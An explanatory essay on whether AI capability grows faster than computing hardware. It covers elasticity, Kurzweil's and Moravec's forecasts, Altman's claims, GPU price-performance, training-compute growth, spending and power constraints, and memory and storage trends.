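# Growth in computing, storage and bandwidth, and whether AI capability rises faster than the hardware behind it

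## The question, and what "super-linear" means

The amount of computing that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century. Many AI forecasts extend a curve of computing power to predict when machines will match people. The quality of these forecasts depends on how much more a system can do with more hardware, which the curve doesn't show. Capability might rise faster than hardware ("super-linear" returns), in proportion to it, or much more slowly.

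### Compute and its units

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. The EU's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, to include any mathematical "operation or assignment" on such numbers, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the international review on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

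A FLOP count measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed, the amount done per second. The two are easy to mix up because many authors write the speed as FLOPS. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition over AI, treats the amount as a stock and the speed as a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOP/s, or a quadrillion operations a second, completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take that machine about 3,200 years, and would take a cluster ten thousand times as fast just under four months.

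Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. Bandwidth is how much data moves per second, whether between a chip and its memory, between chips, or over the internet. A chip can only do arithmetic on numbers that have reached it, so a fast chip on a slow link is idle much of the time.

### Kurzweil and Moravec

The best-known argument from hardware growth comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which proposed that technology speeds up its own development because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the growth rate was increasing. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Any single technique, such as shrinking transistors,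 eventually levels off, but he expected a new one to take over each time.

His model is short. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a speed proportional to V, which together give ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computation grow exponentially as well, so that knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times V. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially. (The general formula he prints for this case actually simplifies to an exponential of t², which is slower. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.) The fitted curve, in calculations per second for $1,000, is

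10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023. Kurzweil estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He therefore forecast that $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023.

These equations describe how hardware and knowledge about hardware affect each other, but none of them has a term for what an AI system can do. Kurzweil uses "returns" to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a technology over time, so his law could hold in full even if each extra unit of hardware added less and less intelligence. He acknowledged that sufficiently powerful hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and he thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design.

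In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. He estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

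Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 200 times as high as Moravec's, if an instruction counts as a calculation. A factor of 200 is under eight doublings, so at one doubling a year the two estimates put the arrival of the hardware about eight years apart. Kurzweil says that errors of this kind move his dates only a little. The hardware date is therefore robust, but when anything intelligent will run on that hardware is a separate question.

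Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec calls that plausible but gives no separate reason for it, so the check is weak.

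His better evidence is historical. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the machines on which AI researchers ran their programs stayed near 1 MIPS, because budgets were small and a growing number of groups shared them. By his account, AI made little progress in those years. After 1990 the power available to a typical program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. He also ranked computer-vision tasks by the power they need. A program needs 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 to follow a grey-scale patch, 100 to follow a road, 1,000 for a rough three-dimensional sense of space, and 10,000 to find objects in clutter.

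This is decent evidence that hardware was holding AI back, but much weaker evidence that capability keeps pace with hardware. Each rung of the ladder takes ten times as much computing power as the one below, so if we simply count rungs, returns diminish steeply. To support his claim of the "same pace", Moravec would need another way of scoring the rungs, and he doesn't give one.

### Altman's three observations

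Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, described diminishing returns in his February essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. By resources he mainly means data, the compute used in training, and inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model). Altman thinks that one can spend arbitrary amounts of money and keep getting predictable gains.

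His next observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His example is the price per token (a word or a piece of one), which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Finally, he holds that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature", and therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

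So Altman accepts that each tenfold increase in resources adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, but he argues for spending more anyway because he thinks the gain comes from the value of that intelligence. Testing that argument requires a definition of returns.

### Elasticity

Let C be compute and Y whatever result one cares about. The elasticity of Y with respect to C is

ε = d log Y / d log C

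or, in words, the percentage change in Y for one per cent more C, with everything else fixed. An elasticity above 1 is super-linear, and doubling the hardware then more than doubles the result. Below 1 is sub-linear. (Economists speak of increasing and decreasing returns, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines those by the same doubling test.) The table shows four possible relations, each scaled so that one unit of hardware gives a result of 1.

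| Relation | Formula | Elasticity | 2 × hardware | 10 × hardware | 100 × hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Y = 1 + log₁₀ C | 0.43 at first, then falling towards 0 | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Power law below 1 | Y = C^0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Linear | Y = C | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Power law above 1 | Y = C^1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 20 | 400 |

The top two rows are nearly the same over the first factor of ten and separate slowly after that, so it can be hard to tell them apart using noisy measurements over a narrow range of hardware. They eventually become very different, because each further tenfold increase in hardware multiplies the power law's value by a fixed factor but only adds a fixed amount to the logarithm's.

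Altman's claims fit into this scheme, with intelligence I equal to log C. If value were exactly exponential in intelligence, V = e^(kI), then V = C^k. This is an ordinary power law, and whether value grows faster than compute depends on k. With k at 0.3, ten times the compute yields twice the value, so value lags behind cost if cost also rises tenfold. With k at 1.3, it yields twenty times the value. But Altman says super-exponential, which means faster than any exponential, so value must eventually outgrow every power of compute. With V = e^(aI²), for example, the elasticity is 2a log C, which rises with compute.

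The case for super-linear returns therefore depends entirely on the claim about value, for which Altman gives no data. He also has a stake in the matter. In a September 2025 post about plans to build data centres, he called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".

### Growth per unit of hardware and growth per year

People who speak of exponential progress in AI usually mean progress over time, which is different from the elasticity. Suppose hardware grows exponentially, as C = C₀e^(gt). If Y depends logarithmically on C, it rises by the same amount every year. If Y follows a power law in C, it is proportional to e^(εgt), which is exponential growth for any positive ε, however small.

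If hardware doubles every year, a result with an elasticity of 0.1 doubles every ten years, one with an elasticity of 0.3 every three years and four months, and one with an elasticity of 1.3 about every nine months. All three grow exponentially, so they are straight lines on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. Exponential AI progress is therefore not evidence of super-linear returns, though writers on both sides of the argument sometimes treat it as such.

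To get from a curve over time to an elasticity, one has to divide one growth rate by the other. If some measure doubles each year while hardware quadruples, the ratio is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. Even this probably flatters the hardware, because algorithms, data and the number of researchers have been growing too, and the division credits hardware with all of it. Altman's falling prices show the problem. He compares his tenfold a year with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, or about 1.6-fold a year. Taking that as the contribution of hardware leaves a factor of about six a year for everything else, such as better algorithms, smaller models and thinner profit margins. (His own example ran faster still. Tenfold a year would make about 30-fold in eighteen months, well short of 150.)

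If hardware growth slows, capability under logarithmic returns follows a less steep straight line, but it doesn't level off as long as hardware keeps growing by some percentage each year. Under a power law, capability takes longer to double.

The discussion so far takes hardware growth as given. The elasticity has a much larger effect when capability feeds back into its own growth. Ord considers AI systems that help to build better AI systems, so that capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^r. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's simpler model. If r is between 0 and 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, A goes to infinity at a finite date, although Ord expects that something would stop any real process first. He also shows that super-linear feedback doesn't always have this effect. If dA/dt = A log A, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth,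 but A follows a double exponential, which stays finite at every date.

### The choice of measure

An elasticity depends on how the result is measured. If a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, returns are logarithmic. Reporting the result as 10^(score/10) makes it proportional to compute, so returns are linear. Reporting it as 10^(score/5) makes it rise with the square of compute, so returns are super-linear. The systems, their answers and their ranking are the same in all three cases, so no further experiment with hardware could show which measure is right.

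Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that people choose. One theory Perrier draws on treats measurement as a mapping from a relation among things, such as "is at least as capable as", to a relation among numbers. If the evidence supports only a ranking, all scales that preserve the ranking are equally good. But an elasticity is meaningful only if the ratios between scores are, which requires a scale with a true zero. For example, adding 100 to every score on a test turns a doubling from 10 to 20 into a rise from 110 to 120, which gives a far smaller elasticity even though the underlying facts are the same.

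Some published numbers are hard to interpret for this reason. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates an exponential trend to AI that is "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The 5,000 describes little beyond the curve unless we know what new things a system can do after one doubling on that scale. The paper concedes that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

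The best remedy is to use units that people already used for other purposes, in which a doubling has a meaning independent of AI. Winning odds, which gamblers use, are one such unit. Chess players' Elo ratings are a logarithmic measure of these odds, with a 400-point lead standing for odds of ten to one. If a program gained 120 points with each doubling of its hardware, its returns could correctly be described as logarithmic in Elo or, against a fixed opponent, as almost exactly linear in odds.

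Capability can also be measured in working time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An employer pays twice as much for eight hours of work as for four, so doubling the horizon has a plain meaning. It's less clear that an eight-hour task is twice as hard as a four-hour one, and the horizon also depends on the tasks in the test and the success rate required.

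Dollars come closest to measuring what investors and governments want to know, and they have a true zero. But they measure demand as well as capability. If ten times the hardware did ten times the useful work, and the extra supply halved the price of that work, revenue would rise only fivefold. The elasticity with respect to hardware would then be 1 for work done and 0.7 for revenue.

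## The cost of computation and how much of it is bought

The compute that goes into an AI system equals the money its developer spends on computing multiplied by the arithmetic each dollar buys. Writers who extrapolate hardware curves, as Kurzweil did, usually mean the arithmetic per dollar, but since 2010 AI compute has grown more through higher spending. Physics and engineering constrain the price of arithmetic, while spending depends on what investors will pay for and how fast anyone can build.

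### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on the chip with the lowest cost per transistor was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to two years, the version people now call Moore's law.

Circuits that add or multiply numbers are made of switches called transistors. Manufacturers print transistors on silicon wafers, and the cost depends much more on the area of silicon and the number of processing steps than on how many transistors fit. Halving the area of a transistor therefore put about twice as many adders and multipliers on a chip for nearly the same money. For several decades smaller transistors also switched faster, so each adder did more additions per second. That gain in speed ended around 2004, when clock speeds levelled off, according to a 2023 essay on Moore's law in the magazine Asterisk.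 Designers have since used extra transistors for more arithmetic units working side by side. This suits neural networks, because training one consists largely of multiplications that can be done at the same time. For the same reason, AI runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first built to calculate many pixels at once.

According to an industry estimate published in Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. If so, Moore's law in its original form, which concerned the cheapest transistor, ended long ago, even though the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Arithmetic still got cheaper, because designers can devote more of a chip to multipliers and use shorter numbers. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the length of its inputs, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about a quarter of the transistors of a 32-bit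 one.

The essay predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030, because heat would start to flip very small transistors at random and because light can't etch details much finer than its wavelength. Stacking transistors in layers might still raise density tenfold by then.

### Two centuries of prices

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest careful record of what computing costs in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using prices and speeds for 253 devices. An adding machine of 1900 and a personal computer of 2006 don't do the same job, so he linked several measures: addition time for the early machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed with memory and word length for the middle period, and standard test programs for recent ones. He expressed performance relative to a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds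 and multiplies two in 80 seconds. His costs include interest, depreciation and operating expenses.

After inflation, the cost of a given amount of computation fell about 7 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Measured in hours of work rather than dollars, it fell 73 trillion-fold. The cost halved about every three and a half years on average, but the pace varied widely. Until the Second World War, computing improved by about 3% a year, roughly as fast as the overall economy. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it can't distinguish that year from the years around it. The cost halved about every 2.4 years between the 1970s and the 1980s, every 11 months between the 1980s and the 1990s, and every 14 months between the 1990s and 2000–2006.

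Kurzweil's double exponential fits this only loosely. Growth sped up over the century as a whole but slowed for long stretches. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the analysis to newer kinds of chip and to cloud computing. They found that costs were still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s, whereas a double exponential predicts that the fall would speed up.

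### What a dollar buys in GPUs

The relevant prices for AI are those of GPUs and similar chips. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware. In its earlier study, Epoch AI merged two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of peak speed per dollar over time. Speeds are for 32-bit numbers unless marked otherwise in the table.

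| GPUs | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| 26 used in machine-learning research | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| 57 with the best value in their month | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| 91 with 16-bit speeds on record | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

Computation per dollar appears to rise faster for the GPUs used in machine-learning research, but the difference from the full set isn't statistically significant. It may also reflect better buying choices. The older GPUs in the research papers were middling value for money and the newer ones were among the best, and a laboratory that makes that switch gets more computation per dollar even if no chip improves. Epoch therefore considers a doubling time of 2.5 years the most reliable figure. It also tested the claim by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that GPUs improve 25-fold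 every five years. That rate would mean a doubling every 13 months, far faster than the data show.

A weakness of this design is that it counts each model once, whether its maker sold a thousand or a million. A 2026 estimate by Epoch AI avoids this by adding up the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 models, and dividing by their total price in constant dollars. This measure of performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

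Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled yearly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. With so few chip generations in the data, the average depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year rather than 49%. But a longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance, which also works out at 49% a year.

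Trade rules also contributed to the flat stretch in average performance per dollar. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export limits on China. It offered a third of the usual performance per dollar, and leaving it out raises that quarter's average by about 8%.

Chip prices also include profit. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. But Google designs the TPU for its own use and gets it at close to manufacturing cost, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. If Nvidia cut its margin or buyers moved to in-house designs, performance per dollar would jump even if the chips themselves were no better.

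Number formats make it harder still to compare studies. A chip can usually do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch's 2026 estimate multiplies operations by their length in bits, which cancels this gain. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds throughout and warns that real performance may be higher, because AI training now uses shorter numbers. The speed gained from shorter numbers is real, but developers can shorten them only a few more times before running out of bits.

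All these series use the peak speed on the specification sheet. According to Asterisk, a chip in a real training run reaches 30 to 75% of its peak at best, because data reaches it too slowly. Realised speed could therefore grow faster or slower than peak speed. For running AI agents, it has recently grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page in November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip links, while capacity for arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold.

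### The price rises of 2026

Neither of Epoch's price series reaches 2026, when prices rose. In November, Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* put the price of the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, at $4,920 more than its January 2025 launch price of $1,999. Buyers now pay 3.5 times as much for the same speed, chiefly because data centres have taken so much of the memory chip supply.

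Rent is the best public signal of the cost of data-centre chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures published in October by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which show that rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* gives a smaller rise of 20 to 70% over the past year. The market is so opaque that even current prices are hard to establish. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53.

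A 35% rent increase cuts the computing that a rental dollar buys by a quarter, and a 160% increase cuts it by more than 60%. These increases show that demand has grown faster than supply, not that chips have become worse, and companies that own their chips or have long contracts don't pay the new rates. Still, price-performance can fall for a year or more while the technology improves.

Rental prices also give a rough estimate of what a large training run would cost. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At $2.74 an hour per chip, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $76 million if the chips ran at peak speed, and about $250 million at a more realistic 30% of peak.

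### Where the growth in training compute came from

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending. Such trends depend partly on which models are included. Epoch AI's study of the largest models left out two versions of the Go program AlphaGo because most of their compute was used to simulate games for training data. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

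The training compute C of a model is a product:

C = N × f × T × u

Here N is the number of chips, f the peak speed of each, T the length of the run and u the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018 among models in the top ten by training compute. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed per chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Only 22 models had figures for u, which seemed to rise by about 10% a year, so Epoch left it out. Total training compute grew 4.17-fold a year. (The three factors multiply to only 3.65, because different models lack different data.)

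This breakdown doesn't separate spending from technology, since a faster chip may also cost more. The speed of the whole cluster, N × f, equals the purchase value of its chips times their price-performance. That speed grew by a factor of 1.69 × 1.41 = 2.38 a year, and dividing this by the growth in price-performance gives the growth in the value of the chips. The table shows the result for three of the estimates above. Its last column is the logarithm of the price-performance factor as a share of the logarithm of 3.65.

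| Source of the price-performance rate | Price-performance | Value of chips | Length of run | Share due to cheaper arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs | 1.33 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 22% |
| Machine-learning GPUs | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 26% |
| Chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.53 | 31% |

Longer runs also cost more money, because nobody else can use the chips in the meantime. If both the value of the chips and the length of the run count as spending, higher spending accounts for about 70 to 80% of the growth, and chips that deliver more computation per dollar account for the rest. The bottom row overstates the chips' contribution because it combines a recent rate with factors measured since 2018. It implies that the average price per chip fell, whereas chips have become more expensive.

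Over ten years, growth of 33 to 49% a year multiplies compute by 17 to 54, while growth of 4.17-fold a year multiplies it by about 1.6 million. A forecaster in 2010 who knew future chip prices exactly but assumed constant budgets would have missed nearly all of the increase.

Of the sources of growth in training compute, longer runs will probably be the first to stop contributing. Chips and algorithms improve during a long run, so beyond some point a developer does better to wait and start later with the improved versions. Epoch AI puts that point at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027 (90% interval 2025–2029). Without the factor of 1.53 from longer runs, and with nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of about 4.2-fold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but their spending would then have to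 grow even faster.

### Clusters, capital and power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, through both more chips and better ones. That is 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.38 derived above from data on training runs. The largest sites have since grown faster. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity in one data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would match the total speed of a mixed fleet). By June 2025 it was 300,000.

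The world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by July AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York state. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

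In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put the year's expected capital spending by the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) at nearly $700 billion. Some of this pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance, so the total overstates spending on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Still, these companies hold a minority of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centres have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or a ninth of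 the January total.

### The case for a slowdown

Forecasts that compute growth would soon slow have a poor record. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI would have to rely less on "more compute" as a strategy. It expected better hardware and algorithms to make up for only part of the slowdown. A year later, an article in Asterisk calculated that training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 if memory speeds kept improving at the same rate and training runs did not get much longer. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶, which already exceeds that limit.

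Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows how much it would earn. They will fund a smaller increase, see what the resulting product earns, and then decide on the next. The pace of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes, and larger projects take longer.

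| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

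Lead times therefore grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch valued OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in 2025 and put its growth at 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. A rough calculation gives a similar delay. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each 2.2-fold increase takes about four months longer than the one before. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five such increases, and the extra months add up to between four and six years.

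The argument has weaknesses, most of which Epoch concedes. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though one to two years is typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might learn to judge returns from tests instead of waiting for sales. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch puts it at a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and says it might be only four months. The argument also concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of their chips to them.

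The figures for 2026 don't show the predicted slowdown in spending. OpenAI's compute budget is growing faster than the 2.2-fold rate that Epoch AI assumed, and Anthropic's is growing faster still. The trend in chip supply is less clear. Epoch finds that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If spending outgrows supply, some of the extra money pays for higher prices, which is consistent with the rise in rents. A company whose budget quadruples while its costs per chip rise by half gets only 2.7 times the compute.

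A shortage of money could limit the growth of computing before construction does. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need to cover the difference with savings, loans or money from new shareholders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, based on a study of Anthropic's building programme. Anthropic is a favourable case, though, since its compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's. In October investors sold shares in data-centre companies with heavy debts, but Elon Musk announced that SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs, as Asianet Newsable reports.

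### How long growth could continue

Epoch's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is the main quantitative case that AI scaling can continue. It estimated that by 2030 a single developer could have 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for a training run, enough for 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 5,000 to 300,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

The forecast can be roughly checked against the 2026 figures. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents kept growing 2.6-fold a year from January 2026, there would be nearly 700 million by January 2030. A developer with a ninth of the total, OpenAI's present share, would have more than 75 million, well inside the forecast's range. If spending stopped growing and capacity rose only about 1.5-fold a year because chips got cheaper, the same developer would have about 8 million, less than even the low estimate. The forecast therefore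 depends on budgets rising rapidly for several more years.

At the January 2026 ratio of power to chips, 700 million H100-equivalents would also need over 450 gigawatts of electricity, close to the average consumption of the United States. Chips will become more efficient. Epoch AI cites a study of over 4,000 GPUs in which speed per watt doubled every three to four years, and at that pace the requirement would fall to around 200 gigawatts. That is still about twenty times the level of early 2026, and the capacity would have to be built in four years. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years each to build.

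Whichever limit comes first, spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. Anthropic's annualised spending of $40 billion, growing fourfold a year, would pass $10 trillion in four years, which is close to a tenth of the world economy. Growth in spending is therefore almost certain to slow around the end of the decade, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. If budgets then grew only as fast as the economy, most of the growth in compute would again have to come from cheaper chips, and compute would double about every two years instead of about every six months.

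## Memory and storage

AI developers pay for memory as well as arithmetic, because a system has to store the numbers it works on and deliver them to the chip in time. For decades, memory has sped up more slowly than arithmetic. Memory got cheaper for most of the computer age, but since late 2025 it has become several times more expensive.

### Four layers of memory

No kind of memory is fast, large and cheap at once, so computers combine several. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a paper on the next decade of AI hardware, recommends keeping the fastest memory close to the processor, with cheaper and slower layers behind it.

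DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory. It holds each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor and loses everything when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but manufacturers stack its chips in layers and place the stack right beside the AI processor. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chip designs, the newest generation, HBM4, has a 2,048-bit interface, twice as wide as the previous generation's. Flash memory, used in solid-state drives (SSDs), stores data as trapped charge, which remains when the power is off. Hard disks store bits as magnetised spots on spinning platters, and reaching a given spot takes several thousandths of a second.

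The table shows what each layer typically holds. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.

| Layer | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, corrections to them, intermediate results | Weights, and working notes on each conversation |
| Ordinary DRAM | Data on its way to the AI chips | Programs and tools that AI agents run |
| Flash | Training data, saved copies of the half-trained model | Model files, documents for the model to look up |
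| Hard disks | Raw data, backups | Logs, backups |

### The long fall in prices

John McCallum, a retired computer scientist, collected the best-known record of memory prices, which begins in 1957. After correcting it for inflation, AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that the price fell about 36% a year up to 2018, halving about every year and a half. From 2010 it fell only 15% a year, halving about every four years. A second series gives similar rates, 33% and 12%, though AI Impacts warns that the two may share sources. As the fall in memory prices slowed, the price of GPU arithmetic was still halving about every two and a half years.

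Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues McCallum's series to 2026 using Amazon listings. It records the cheapest retail price in each period, which can differ a lot from what a data centre pays under contract. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has no public market, so the only price figures are scattered estimates from analysts.

Disks improved in a similar way. In 2005 Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* described a trend now named after Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Disks had become about a thousand times as dense in under fifteen years, reaching 110 billion bits per square inch. That was hardly faster than processor speed was growing, although the magazine called processors' 18-month doubling a snail's pace by comparison. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, which over fifteen years is one every 18 months.

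Kryder expected hard drives to store a trillion bits per square inch by about 2011. Density did pass that mark, but Tom's Hardware reports that around 2021 it had been stuck near 1.1 trillion for several years. It had risen tenfold in about sixteen years, after rising a thousandfold in the previous fifteen. Manufacturers kept raising the capacity of each drive partly by adding platters, which costs more than packing bits closer together.

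The price per byte of disk storage fell by about 50% a year from 1996 to 2003, 34% a year from 2003 to 2010, and 11% a year from 2010 to 2017. Backblaze, a storage company that buys drives in bulk, paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in November 2022, a fall of about 14% a year. These figures come from its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*, which is based on more than 265,000 drives.

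Even at the slower pace, disks are a trivial expense for a language model. Twenty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, take up 80 terabytes. That much disk space costs about $1,150 at Backblaze's 2022 price, while a large training run costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Video takes far more space, and a working system needs spare copies and faster drives, but cheaper disks alone would do little for text models, unlike cheaper fast memory.

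### The memory wall

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, compared the growth of arithmetic speed with that of memory bandwidth in server hardware. Over twenty years peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Compounded over the whole period, arithmetic became 60,000 times as fast and memory 100 times. In the time it takes to fetch a byte, a processor can therefore do 600 times as many operations as it could at the start. (Part of the speed-up comes from shorter numbers, which also take fewer bytes to fetch, so this somewhat overstates the problem.)

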